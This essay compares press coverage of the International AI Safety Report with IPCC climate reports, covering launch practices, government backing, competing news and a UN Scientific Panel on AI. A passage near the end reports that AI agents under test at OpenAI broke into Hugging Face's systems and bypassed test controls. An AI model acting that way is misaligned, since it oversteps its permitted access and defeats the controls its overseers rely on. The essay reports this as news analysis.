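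By the time of the synthesis report in March 2023, this had become a well-documented routine. The IPCC's *Opening of the media registration* (2023) required a letter of assignment from an editor and a press card. Reporters without a card could provide three recent articles and photo identification instead, and a UN press badge was enough on its own. Reporters had to tick a separate box to get the embargoed summary, and the IPCC warned that anyone who published early would lose access to future embargoed material. More than 780 journalists registered for the press conference, held in Interlaken, Switzerland, when it was morning in New York and evening in Bangkok. The report was meant to combine six earlier ones, so the journalists can't have come mainly for new findings.

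The IPCC also publishes its summaries and the accompanying press releases in the other official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Other organisations sometimes produce unofficial translations into more languages.

### A free hand with the text

Bengio's team does not have to wait for an approval session. Its reviewers, including the Expert Advisory Panel, only comment on drafts, and Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 edition's writers, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content. The previous edition followed procedures that the chair and the panel had agreed on, according to the UK government (2025).

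A disclaimer at the front of the 2026 edition states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Bengio, the chair, still takes ultimate responsibility for the report.

This freedom should make publicity easier. The team can set a release date without worrying that delegates will still be negotiating the night before. It can write press materials from a finished text and choose the summary's wording itself.

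The International AI Safety Report has also kept its summaries short. The 2026 edition opens with one page of key developments and a three-page executive summary, and a separate Extended Summary for Policymakers provides more detail. By contrast, SR15's Summary for Policymakers was 32 pages long as a published booklet. A reporter with an hour to file would find the AI report's executive summary much easier to use, since it gives each risk its own labelled paragraph.

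### Press releases and little else

The UK government and Mila announced the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report on 29 January 2025, and Bengio presented it at the École normale supérieure in Paris eight days later, as Kenya's The Standard reported. This split the coverage into two smaller rounds. At an IPCC launch, the release, the presentation and most of the interviews happen on a single day.

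Bengio's office issued the press release for the second full edition through PR Newswire on 3 February 2026. It listed six highlights and quoted Bengio and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. On 5 February the office reissued the release, marked as an update "for completeness", with the facts unchanged. According to a note at the end of the PR Newswire version, the office had added a link to the report in the first paragraph and a quotation from Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, which was about to host the summit. The quotation came word for word from Vaishnaw's foreword to the report. Both additions could have gone out on the first day, when reporters were most likely to need them.

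The release seems to have had some influence on coverage, though its writers and the Guardian may just have considered the same points important. Five of Milmo's seven takeaways in the Guardian match one of the release's six highlights. One of these is deepfakes, which the release promoted to a highlight and the Guardian put in its headline. The other two takeaways, on AI companions and jobs, do not appear in the release, so Milmo had clearly read further.

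Bengio's office also had more freedom than the IPCC's press officers to choose what to emphasise. Its press release states that AI can complete some programming tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". The figure in the report's own list of key developments is about half an hour. Both can be true, because the list refers to tasks that AI agents complete reliably, while the release doesn't require reliability. But a reporter who read only the release would have seen only the more dramatic figure.

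The release mentions neither an embargo nor a press conference, though the launch may have had either. Some journalists must have seen the report early, because the Guardian published a detailed list of its contents at 5 a.m. on the day of release, and in January 2025 the Associated Press had an interview with Bengio ready on publication day. It is unclear whether any journalist could register for early access, as with the IPCC, or whether Bengio's office approached a few reporters it knew. If the office approached only a few, that would help explain why so few newsrooms wrote their own stories, since the rest would have had to start work on the morning of the release.

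It is also unclear whether the team has translated any of its summaries. If they are only in English, reporters in much of the world have to translate them or wait for an agency to do it.

Bengio has since taken part in a launch more like the IPCC's. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General introduced the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI at a press briefing, where Bengio and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, presented the findings by video. The Secretary-General gave the IPCC similar support in 2021, using the phrase "code red". No edition of the International AI Safety Report appears to have had such a launch.

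### One passage from each summary

Both bodies have published a statement about the years around 2030, so the two statements can be compared fairly directly. In SR15, the IPCC wrote that warming is "likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052" if it continues at the current rate. The full sentence has 20 words and is labelled "high confidence".

In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, for AI between now and 2030, "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Their sentence has 39 words, nearly twice as many, because it gives examples of what might cause a slowdown or an acceleration.

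The IPCC gave a pair of dates, hedged them once with a word that stands for a fixed range of probabilities, and set a condition. In the AI report, "plausible" and "could" have no fixed meaning, and the three possibilities cover almost everything except AI getting worse. A journalist is unlikely to misreport the AI report's sentence, but is also unlikely to put it in a headline.

It isn't harder to read, though. Bengio's team used everyday words throughout and opened the paragraph with a plainer 17-word sentence, saying roughly that AI's path is uncertain but current trends point to further improvement. An editor could have turned that into "AI likely to keep improving until 2030, experts say" with only slight exaggeration.

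The IPCC sentence behind most of the "12 years" coverage is much less inviting. It describes emissions in "model pathways with no or limited overshoot" and gives an "interquartile range" after each main figure. The Guardian still found a deadline in it, so in this case, at least, a usable date made up for wording that few members of the public would understand.

One pair of sentences can't represent two long documents, and a different pair could have made the AI report look more definite. Its finding that an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in some real software is as definite as anything in SR15. But these two passages are comparable because both describe a future that depends on what people do next.

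### The IPCC learned publicity late

The IPCC launched its reports without most of these arrangements for nearly 20 years. From its first assessment in 1990 through its fourth in 2007, the year it won the Nobel Peace Prize, it never issued its own press release to present a report. Lynn and Peeva explain that some governments would have considered it improper for the organisation to highlight some findings over others.

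Nearly everything that journalists now expect from an IPCC launch came in with the fifth assessment cycle, which ran from 2008 to 2015:

- press releases
- headline statements
- media training for authors
- embargoed summaries and interviews
- press conferences streamed live
- a plan for dealing with leaked drafts.

The IPCC adopted its first official communications strategy in 2012. According to *Communications*, this followed controversies and growing outside pressure, and the IPCC had also been criticized for how it communicated uncertainty and acknowledged errors.

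The IPCC's communications staff remained small. The secretariat went from one specialist to three during the fifth cycle and later added a temporary fourth. In the sixth cycle, each working group also hired its own specialists, who could advise authors while they were still writing. The IPCC also uses outside help for launches. The World Meteorological Organization lent an officer for SR15, and the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports UN work, paid for experts to handle logistics, monitor the media and schedule interviews.

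Much of this work now goes on between reports. The IPCC's *Communications and Outreach Activities* (2026) records four media training sessions that an outside contractor ran for 22 members of its Bureau, the group of scientists elected to lead it. Over the winter of 2025–26 its chair, by then Jim Skea, also had media engagements with Agence France-Presse, *Le Monde*, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, among others. The IPCC had no major report to launch in those months, but it was keeping in touch with the journalists who would cover the next one.

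Bengio's team has nothing comparable on record. Its secretariat had 14 named staff in 2026, but their jobs aren't listed. The PR Newswire release for the first key update listed two press contacts, the press offices of Mila and the British technology ministry, and the release AAP carried for the second listed the same two. Both offices have plenty of other things to publicise. The ministry's is probably larger than the IPCC's entire communications team, so the AI report may be less short of press officers than of people whose main job is to promote it.

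The AI report is well ahead of where the IPCC was at the same age, though. The UK government issued a press release for its first version in May 2024. The IPCC became one of the best-known scientific bodies in the world before it wrote press releases, so its launches can't be the original source of its fame.

### Both bodies write for policymakers

Intended audience does not explain the gap, because both reports are aimed at policymakers. According to *Communications*, the IPCC's strategy names two primary audiences: the UN and its negotiations, above all those under the climate treaty, and governments and policymakers at all levels. Scientists, teachers, businesses and campaigners are secondary. Bengio and colleagues also present their report as an aid to policymakers, and their Extended Summary, like the IPCC's summary, has "for Policymakers" in its title.

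The intended audience therefore explains very little of the difference in coverage. The AI report might even have an advantage, because its summary is shorter and plainer. After the IPCC's fifth assessment, some senior policymakers wanted a "Summary for Citizens" alongside their own. Lynn and Peeva suggest that the talking points from SR15 could count as one, which shows how far the official text was from being a summary for citizens.

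IPCC officials see a tension between serving a core readership, which keeps the reports relevant to policy, and reaching as many people as possible, which gives them visibility. They justify the wider effort by pointing to "widespread and growing interest" from the public. By their account, the public took an interest first and the IPCC expanded its outreach in response, so some of its publicity must be a result of its press coverage rather than a cause of it.

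Outreach to officials can also reach journalists indirectly. In the eight days after SR15's release, authors and other IPCC speakers presented it in Canberra, Hanoi, Seoul, Tokyo, Geneva, London, Delhi and Washington, mainly for negotiators and other policymakers. Every stop gave local reporters a reason to write about the report again, which may partly explain why its coverage held up for three weeks. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the IPCC held 26 events about SR15 and its other work. The AI report's summits could prompt coverage in the same way, but each lasts only a few days and is full of other announcements.

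### Do better launches bring more coverage?

People who have run IPCC launches believe that how a report is launched affects its coverage. Lynn and Peeva credit the record coverage in August 2021 to an extensive programme of interviews and briefings, and report that journalists praised the materials for their clarity. The IPCC called the United Nations Foundation's help with SR15 "decisive". These opinions are informed, but they come from people judging their own work after successful launches.

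The three special reports of 2018 and 2019 provide a rough test, since the IPCC launched them all within a year and in nearly the same way.

| | SR15, October 2018 | Land, August 2019 | Ocean and ice, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | About two days | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| Group briefings under embargo | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Press conference | 90 minutes, streamed | 90 minutes, streamed | 60 minutes, streamed |
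| Interviews | 157, all on launch day | 91, some under embargo | 108, some under embargo |
| Outside help | World Meteorological Organization and UN Foundation | World Meteorological Organization and UN Foundation | UN Foundation |

The launches were similar, but SR15 got more articles in two days than either of the others got in a week. Its embargo was a day longer than the land report's. The IPCC thought the shorter embargo had not hurt coverage of the land report, but it had no way to know what coverage a longer one would have brought. SR15 also had six advance briefings, compared with two for the land report. An extra day to write and four more briefings seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

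The land report had 42 percent fewer interviews than SR15, and the ocean report had 31 percent fewer. Authors give interviews when journalists ask for them, so a high number mostly reflects interest that reporters already had and can't be counted as a cause of the coverage in the same way as a briefing.

Some of the most effective publicity for the land report was unplanned. As the approval session opened, the Guardian ran a story based on a leaked draft, about the need to eat less meat. The IPCC complained that the story was unbalanced and had set the tone for much of the reporting and for the questions at the press conference. Yet the most shared article the IPCC found on the report was also about diet. Its press officers had prepared talking points, briefings and a video, but the diet angle came from the leaked draft.

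SR15 and the 2019 reports all had professional launches, but the 2019 reports received less coverage, so a professional launch doesn't guarantee coverage on the scale of SR15. It may still help. Comparing newspaper coverage of the 2007 and 2013 assessments would be a better test, because the IPCC presented the first without a press release and the second with one. However, the science and the politics also changed between the two.

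The most likely benefit of a better launch for the AI report is a wider spread of stories. The launch could include a summary in six languages, open registration for an embargoed copy, and a list of twenty writers willing to talk, with their languages and subjects. These additions would cost little, help reporters outside Britain and Canada, and give newsrooms someone to quote besides Bengio. They might double the number of original stories, but the AI report would still have far fewer than even the land report.

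Part of SR15's launch was also outside the IPCC's control. On the day of release, the governments of Germany, Norway, Spain and Switzerland held their own press conferences, which IPCC authors joined in person or by video link. A press office can offer speakers for such events, but they happen only if a government wants to hold them.

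## Is the difference one of standing with governments?

Bengio's team could copy the IPCC's launches, but it cannot secure the same government involvement on its own. Governments commission the IPCC's reports, approve the summaries and then use the results when they argue about climate policy. News coverage of an IPCC release is therefore about 195 governments as well as the scientists. Governments are much less involved in the AI report, and no treaty talks depend on its next edition.

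### What standing would add

Governments approve each IPCC summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown. A minister can hardly call a sentence alarmist after their own delegates agreed to it, and reporters can quote the sentence to any government that ignores it. The members of the UN climate treaty also meet every year, so the findings come up again when negotiators argue over how to respond. That gives editors a reason to take a report seriously on the day it comes out.

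The AI report does not commit anyone to anything. Bengio and colleagues describe the Expert Advisory Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". Some panel members are civil servants, but governments have also picked academics and people from companies. Japan's nominee for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* worked for Sony, and nobody would take the nomination as a promise by the Japanese government to act on the findings.

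Some readers didn't see the report as international. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called it a "U.K. government report", even though the notice came from a university whose researchers had contributed to it. The mistake is understandable, since the British government commissioned the report and owns the copyright. An editor in Jakarta or Chicago who sees it the same way will treat it as foreign news, and probably as a minor story.

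### From safety to action to impact

The AI report's closest equivalent to the climate talks is the series of summits it precedes. The purpose of these summits changed, as their names reflect. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. There was also a meeting in Seoul between the British and French summits.

Governments agreed at Bletchley Park to work together on potentially "catastrophic risks", as the Associated Press wrote in January 2025. In Seoul, companies made safety pledges and world leaders backed a network of public AI safety institutes. For Paris, French officials planned a common declaration on AI development and a pledge on sustainability.

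Ministers' forewords to the AI report shifted in the same direction. In 2025 Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", though they insisted that nobody would adopt it without safety. A year later Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and asked for fair access to computing power and data. These aims are reasonable, especially for India, but Bengio's team had just narrowed the report to emerging risks at the frontier of AI, so it was concentrating on safety as the summits moved on to other subjects.

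It is hard to name a summit decision that depended on any edition. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in another foreword that the New Delhi summit would "showcase" the 2026 report, which falls short of negotiating over it. Bengio seemed aware of the limits. In a launch interview, published as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that the next step was up to policymakers.

Policymakers have had trouble agreeing on anything firmer. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) states in its headline that a five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress. The Russian newspaper cites AI100, a project that argues rules are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries were moving further apart. Reporters can ask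 what an IPCC finding means for the next climate conference, but they have no equivalent question to ask about the AI report.

### The missing American nominee

Government support was part of what made the AI report news in January 2025. The UK government's press release described the report as "mandated by" more than 30 countries, including France, China and the United States. The Associated Press used slightly stronger wording in its second paragraph, calling the report "backed by" the United States and China, and presented this as rare cooperation between rivals. Their rivalry was already in the headlines because of DeepSeek.

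"Backed by" overstated the governments' support. The 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported its development. The visible American contribution was one panel member, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio's team stopped writing in early December 2024, so the United States took part under President Biden, who left office nine days before publication. The Associated Press did note that President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI safety policies on his first day.

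The panel list in the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States. Harry Booth reported for TIME that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the report. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions. Nobody has established why the administration withdrew. It may have disliked the contents, or it may have been retreating from international agreements in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Department of Commerce did not respond to Booth's questions.

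TIME described the report as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, but it isn't obvious what there was to sign. The published document has no signatures, only a list of nominees and two ministers' forewords. The PR Newswire announcement was worded more carefully than the British release of 2025. It described the report as backed by the panel, whose members came from over 30 countries and organisations, and did not claim that the countries themselves backed it.

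### Did the refusal make news?

The United States' withdrawal from the second edition drew limited coverage. TIME's AI newsletter led with the withdrawal, under the headline "U.S. snubs international AI safety report", and put the findings below it. It also suggested that the absence of the leading AI country called the report's mission into question. A few newsletters covered the story, including Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, which accused the United States of refusing to back an international scientific consensus.

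China Daily's story on the 2026 edition, by contrast, highlighted the report's mention of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Including the Guardian's list, there are at least three known general news stories on that edition. Two of the three focus on what a particular government had done, which is some evidence that a report's standing with governments matters to editors.

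It is unclear whether any other large news organisation reported the American refusal. Such disputes can reach a wider audience, as a vote at the United Nations nine days later shows. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio would co-chair. According to the UN, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence.

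The Star Tribune's headline *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* continued "over US objections". Newsday and the Philippine Inquirer ran the same agency story, as did The Pioneer in India under the title *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Euronews (2026) also covered the vote and linked it to researchers who had just left Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings.

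So within ten days the same administration rejected two scientific assessments of AI, and the second rejection reached readers on three continents. The UN vote gave reporters a date, a tally and an official willing to be quoted. A government that leaves the AI report's panel simply disappears from a list, and in this case somebody had to notice and ask Bengio about it. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the creation of a UN body would have been news even if the Americans had voted yes.)

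### The IPCC at the same age

Perhaps the AI report only needs time. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, two years after its founding. The second full edition of the AI report came out a little over two years after the Bletchley summit, so the two projects were about the same age when these reports appeared.

But the IPCC had political standing before it published anything. The UN General Assembly had given it a mandate to assess the science (Freudenburg, 2010). DeSmog's *Rising Industry Hysteria and the IPCC Call for Change* (2014) says that President George H. W. Bush opened the IPCC's third meeting, in Washington in February 1990, and that the finished report went to the General Assembly that October. Governments signed the UN climate treaty in 1992.

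The United States had wanted governments involved from the start. According to All Our Yesterdays' *May 28, 1990* (2025), a post on a climate history site, American officials felt that scientists had rushed governments into acting on the ozone layer and didn't want that repeated. If that is right, government control of the IPCC began partly as a way to restrain its scientists. That control may still have given them more authority than they would have had alone.

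The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, also appeared when newspapers were already very interested in climate change. In *Climate changes in the news*, Carvalho (2000) counted climate articles in the British press over thirteen years. The largest rise was between 1988 and 1989, when the number grew five- to tenfold. Coverage peaked in 1990 in the *Times* and the *Independent*, and that year was the second highest in the *Guardian*.

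Carvalho's yearly totals don't show how many articles were about the IPCC. The big jump in articles came before the first assessment, so the assessment can't have caused it but may have benefited from it. The one placement on record is modest, with the *Canberra Times* running its story about the science report on page 11 under the headline "Global warming is really here: UN".

The amount of coverage given to the second assessment, in 1995, is less clear. *Cultural Circuits of Climate Change in U.K. Broadsheet Newspapers, 1985–2003* (Carvalho and Burgess, 2005) divides British reporting into three phases, and 1995 falls near the end of the second, but that doesn't show how prominent the report was. The American press was slow to reflect the IPCC's findings. According to a ScienceBlog summary of a study by the Boykoffs, scientists had reached general agreement by late 1990 that the world should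 act on warming, and American coverage still lagged behind them in 2001.

The early record therefore gives little support to the idea that a new body only has to wait for better coverage. By the time the IPCC was two years old, a president had attended its meeting and a treaty was in prospect, yet American reporters did not accept its conclusions for another decade. Age did not guarantee lasting coverage either. In 2013, when the IPCC was 25, Carbon Brief found that British newspaper coverage of its new report had all but ended within a week.

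Standing with governments also can't explain why the land report of August 2019 drew many fewer articles than SR15 and about a sixth of its social media response. The same governments had approved both summaries by the same procedure, ten months apart, and both reports fed into the same climate talks, so their standing was equal.

Standing with governments could still explain why even the less covered of the two IPCC reports had over 2,000 different headlines in a week. On that view, government backing guarantees a minimum of attention to IPCC reports but not to the AI report, and other factors determine how much more each IPCC report gets.

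### The same chair with the UN behind him

The UN Scientific Panel on AI provides something close to a test of whether standing with governments explains the difference in coverage. Bengio, who chairs the AI report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel covers many of the same risks as the report, and neither makes policy recommendations. But the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with a forum for governments to discuss its findings, according to the UN.

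| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel on AI | AI report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate | UN General Assembly and member governments | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Who settles the text | Governments approve the summary | The panel's 40 experts | The chair and writers |
| Talks it feeds | Yearly climate treaty negotiations | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A different summit each time |

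The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes the dialogue as two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society. Governments take part as members of the UN, though the dialogue isn't a treaty negotiation. The panel's next report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

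According to the United Nations transcript, reporters from ten news organisations asked questions at the launch. The organisations included Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Al Jazeera, the South African and Canadian public broadcasters, and the *Economic Times* of India. Many news organisations keep correspondents at the UN, so reporters are already in the building when a report is launched there. No edition of the AI report is known to have drawn a comparable group of reporters.

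The resulting stories also spread widely. The Express Tribune in Pakistan ran a Reuters story as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Jerusalem Post in Israel seems to have run it too, under a headline that garbled the warning, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), which consists largely of the press release. The Kurdish network Rudaw, whose correspondent had asked Ressa a question, ran its own story, which opened with the lack of any guarantee that AI will stay under human control.

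In Abu Dhabi, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026) attributed the warning to the UN as a whole. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, did something similar. Headlines on the AI report in 2025 had credited "experts" or used a long title that few readers knew. "UN" is two letters long and needs no explanation, as the *Canberra Times* had found in 1990.

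That makes at least five separate stories, close to the roughly six known general news stories on the AI report's January 2025 edition. Nobody has counted all the coverage of either, so it isn't known whether the UN panel got more. The known stories about the panel did have a wider geographical spread, with original reporting or reprints in Abu Dhabi, Beijing, Erbil, Jerusalem and Karachi.

The UN panel's findings were not much easier to report than the AI report's. Reuters said that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, which is similar to a figure in the AI report. The panel's central problem was again the evidence dilemma. No known headline on the AI report had used it in February, but in July, when the UN was presenting it, Reuters put it in the second paragraph and Engadget's headline about struggling policymakers came fairly close to it.

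Other changes may also have affected coverage. The Secretary-General had helped to launch the report, and the panel published its summary in six languages. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, a claim likely to attract coverage. AI was also a bigger political subject by then. Al Jazeera's reporter, for example, asked about two advanced models that the American government had just allowed back into use. UN backing brings better launches, so we can't separate the effect of the backing from that of the launch by looking at the panel's coverage.

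Governments did not agree the text, so if UN backing helped the panel's coverage, that suggests line-by-line approval isn't essential. At the launch, AFP's reporter compared the panel with the IPCC and asked whether describing the science was enough, since that had not worked for the climate. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when it mixes with political preferences, and gave the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as an example. People with experience of that process had advised the UN to keep science and policy apart.

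### A warning with an incident attached

The panel's next publication was a short brief about a security breach. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

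The press release also supplied a phrase. It said that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", and that word appeared in the headlines of three outlets the same day:

- Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, for Gizmodo
- Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026)
- IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

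The UN's news service used it too, in a story that ran as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). All three headlines name the UN, and two also mention what the agents had done. Wright's article begins with the "Summer of Rogue AI" before introducing the panel. A day later, AFP took a calmer angle. Its story ran in India as Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), with a headline about the panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

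This UN brief is best compared with the AI report's two key updates of late 2025, which no newspaper or broadcaster is known to have covered. The brief received at least four news stories in two days. The incident, the UN's name and the timing were all different, so any of them could explain the difference in coverage.

The July report had the UN's name but no single incident at its centre, and it drew about as many known stories as the September brief. UN backing therefore seems to have been enough to get some coverage, though the incident probably had more influence on what reporters wrote. This comparison rests on a handful of articles, and a full count could show that September's coverage was several times larger.

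Journalists would also have written about AI that week without the panel's warning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that AI was a major topic at the General Assembly and then during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even the Chinese leader's position. Governments were already arguing about AI when the panel released its warning.

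The panel's standing also brought it closer scrutiny. In July, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticised the preliminary report's description of the technology. Four days after the September brief, Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation into links between the supposedly independent panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The International AI Safety Report has the same chair as the panel and covers the same companies, but no newspaper seems to have considered it powerful enough to investigate.

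## Did other AI news crowd the report out?

The three main editions of the International AI Safety Report came out in weeks with plenty of other AI news, and some of their findings were becoming dated before publication. Both problems probably reduced the report's coverage somewhat. But when the IPCC released a report four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, its coverage fell by far less than the gap in coverage between the AI report and a typical IPCC release.

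### The week of each release

The interim report, published on Friday 17 May 2024, had the worst timing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on Monday 13 May, and Google opened its annual developers' conference the next day. Then Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, announced that they were leaving. On the day the interim report came out, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

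An editor with room for one AI safety story that Friday would probably have picked the one about OpenAI, because it involved a famous company and a public quarrel. Hemmadi's article for The Logic covered both the report and OpenAI, but it discussed OpenAI only in the last paragraph.

In January 2025 the rival story was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a cheap model on 20 January that performed almost as well as the best American ones. On Monday 27 January, investors sold off technology shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Bengio's team published the first full edition of the report two days later.

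This edition has the strongest known coverage of any edition, and DeepSeek seems to have helped rather than taking space from it. DeepSeek had suddenly given general reporters a reason to write about AI and governments, and at least three of the edition's stories mentioned it. The Guardian's news story led with DeepSeek, Euronews mentioned it in the fourth paragraph, and the syndicated story about the speech included comments Bengio made about it in Paris.

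The known stories can't show whether other AI news crowded the report out, though, because they are the ones that editors ran. If other newsrooms dropped the report that week to write about Nvidia's share price, there is no record of that decision.

The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, also coincided with a sharp fall in the shares of software and legal information companies after Anthropic released tools for automating office work. The day before, SpaceX had announced that it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The report had a section on jobs, so a reporter could have connected it to the fall in shares, but the known general news stories covered deepfakes and AI companions, the missing American nominee, and Chinese companies' safety commitments. The report was easier to connect to the news in 2025, when the big story was a contest between two countries whose nominees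 both sat on its panel.

The first key update competed for coverage with a different kind of news. On 14 October 2025, the day before the update's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. A short paper on AI capabilities was unlikely to get as much coverage as that announcement.

Quiet weeks in AI were rare by 2025, so Bengio's team could have gained little by moving a release a few days to avoid other news. The approaching summits also limited its choice of dates.

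### What a war did to an IPCC report

Two parts of the IPCC's sixth assessment are a rough test of how much competing news affects coverage. The physical science part came out on 9 August 2021, during a summer of fires and floods. The part on impacts and adaptation came out on 28 February 2022, when most newsrooms were covering the invasion of Ukraine.

For their study of deadlines, Painter and colleagues collected articles from the same outlets over the two days from each release and removed repeats, so the coverage can be compared directly.

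| Outlets | Articles, 9–10 August 2021 | Articles, 28 February–1 March 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 8 | −68% |
| Britain | 24 | 13 | −46% |
| India | 28 | 19 | −32% |
| Africa | 19 | 19 | None |
| Reuters | 7 | 8 | +14% |
| Total | 103 | 67 | −35% |

American television cut back more than these outlets did as a whole. ABC, CBS, NBC, PBS and CNN spent 15 minutes on the February report on the day it came out, according to Media Matters' *National TV news' coverage of the latest IPCC report*. Fisher and Cooper's figures for August 2021 add up to 55 minutes on the same five networks. Fox had not covered the February report when Media Matters published its count.

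The war in Ukraine left newsrooms with fewer reporters for climate stories, as well as less space. In the Reuters Institute's *As an oil-funded war ravages Ukraine, climate coverage struggles*, the Polish climate reporter Patryk Strzałkowski describes writing an article on the IPCC report during a night shift of live war coverage. Jana Václavíková, who worked on a four-person foreign desk in the Czech Republic, wasn't sure there would be time to write one. One of the four was trying to get out of Ukraine. In South Africa, the *Daily Maverick* asked some of its climate specialists to write about the invasion instead.

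A weak launch can't explain the fall. A record number of authors and IPCC officials, more than 150, signed up to give interviews, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2022). More than 100 science reporters attended embargoed briefings the day before the release.

The February report might have had less coverage than the August report even without the war, because the August report was the first part of a new assessment. The Scandinavian newspapers that Fridén and Hersvik studied also gave the first part the most articles.

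The number of articles in Africa didn't fall, and Aoyagi and colleagues found that African newspapers ran more climate stories in February and March 2022 than in the same months of any earlier year they had monitored. The war was further away, and the February report was about the effects of climate change on each region, which gave African editors a local story.

MeCCO's *Climate breakdown is accelerating rapidly* (2022), the Boulder observatory's summary for February, describes coverage of the IPCC report as moderate but not abundant across 126 outlets, and reproduces front pages about Ukraine from the day of release. It also reports that newspapers' climate coverage fell 7 percent from January, but this doesn't help measure the war's effect, because February is about 10 percent shorter than January and the IPCC published on the last day of the month.

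Coverage of the IPCC had at least partly recovered by April, when it released the part on cutting emissions. Climate Foresight's *Global media reactions to the IPCC's mitigation report* cites the IPCC's count of about 5,600 articles in the first 24 hours, while the war was still in the headlines. That is between the first-day totals for the 2019 land and ocean reports, both published before the war.

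Rival news can take airtime without being important. CJR, the journalism review, compared the 22 minutes that American broadcast networks gave the IPCC's August 2021 report with the 212 minutes that ABC, CBS and NBC had given in one day that July to Jeff Bezos's short trip into space. Nearly nine of the 22 minutes were on PBS, which the Bezos figure doesn't include, so the comparison understates the gap.

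A release also doesn't need a quiet week to succeed. SR15 received attention in 2018 although it came out two days after the United States Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court, following weeks of bitter argument, and two days before Hurricane Michael hit Florida. Drilled, a climate news site, credits some of that attention to a news cycle with fewer crises, despite these events.

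These figures give a rough estimate of how much coverage the AI report could have lost. Reversing the 35 percent fall in Painter and colleagues' count would multiply coverage by about 1.5, and reversing the fall on American television would multiply it by almost four. The January 2025 edition had a dozen or so known stories, so even the larger multiple would give fewer than 50, compared with over 2,000 different headlines for the land report.

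The estimate could be too low, because competing news may displace a larger share of the coverage of a less established report. In a busy week, a newsroom that always covers the IPCC will run a shorter story, while one that was only considering the AI report will drop it. But competing news would explain most of the gap only if it displaced nearly all coverage of every edition of the AI report.

### How quickly the findings went out of date

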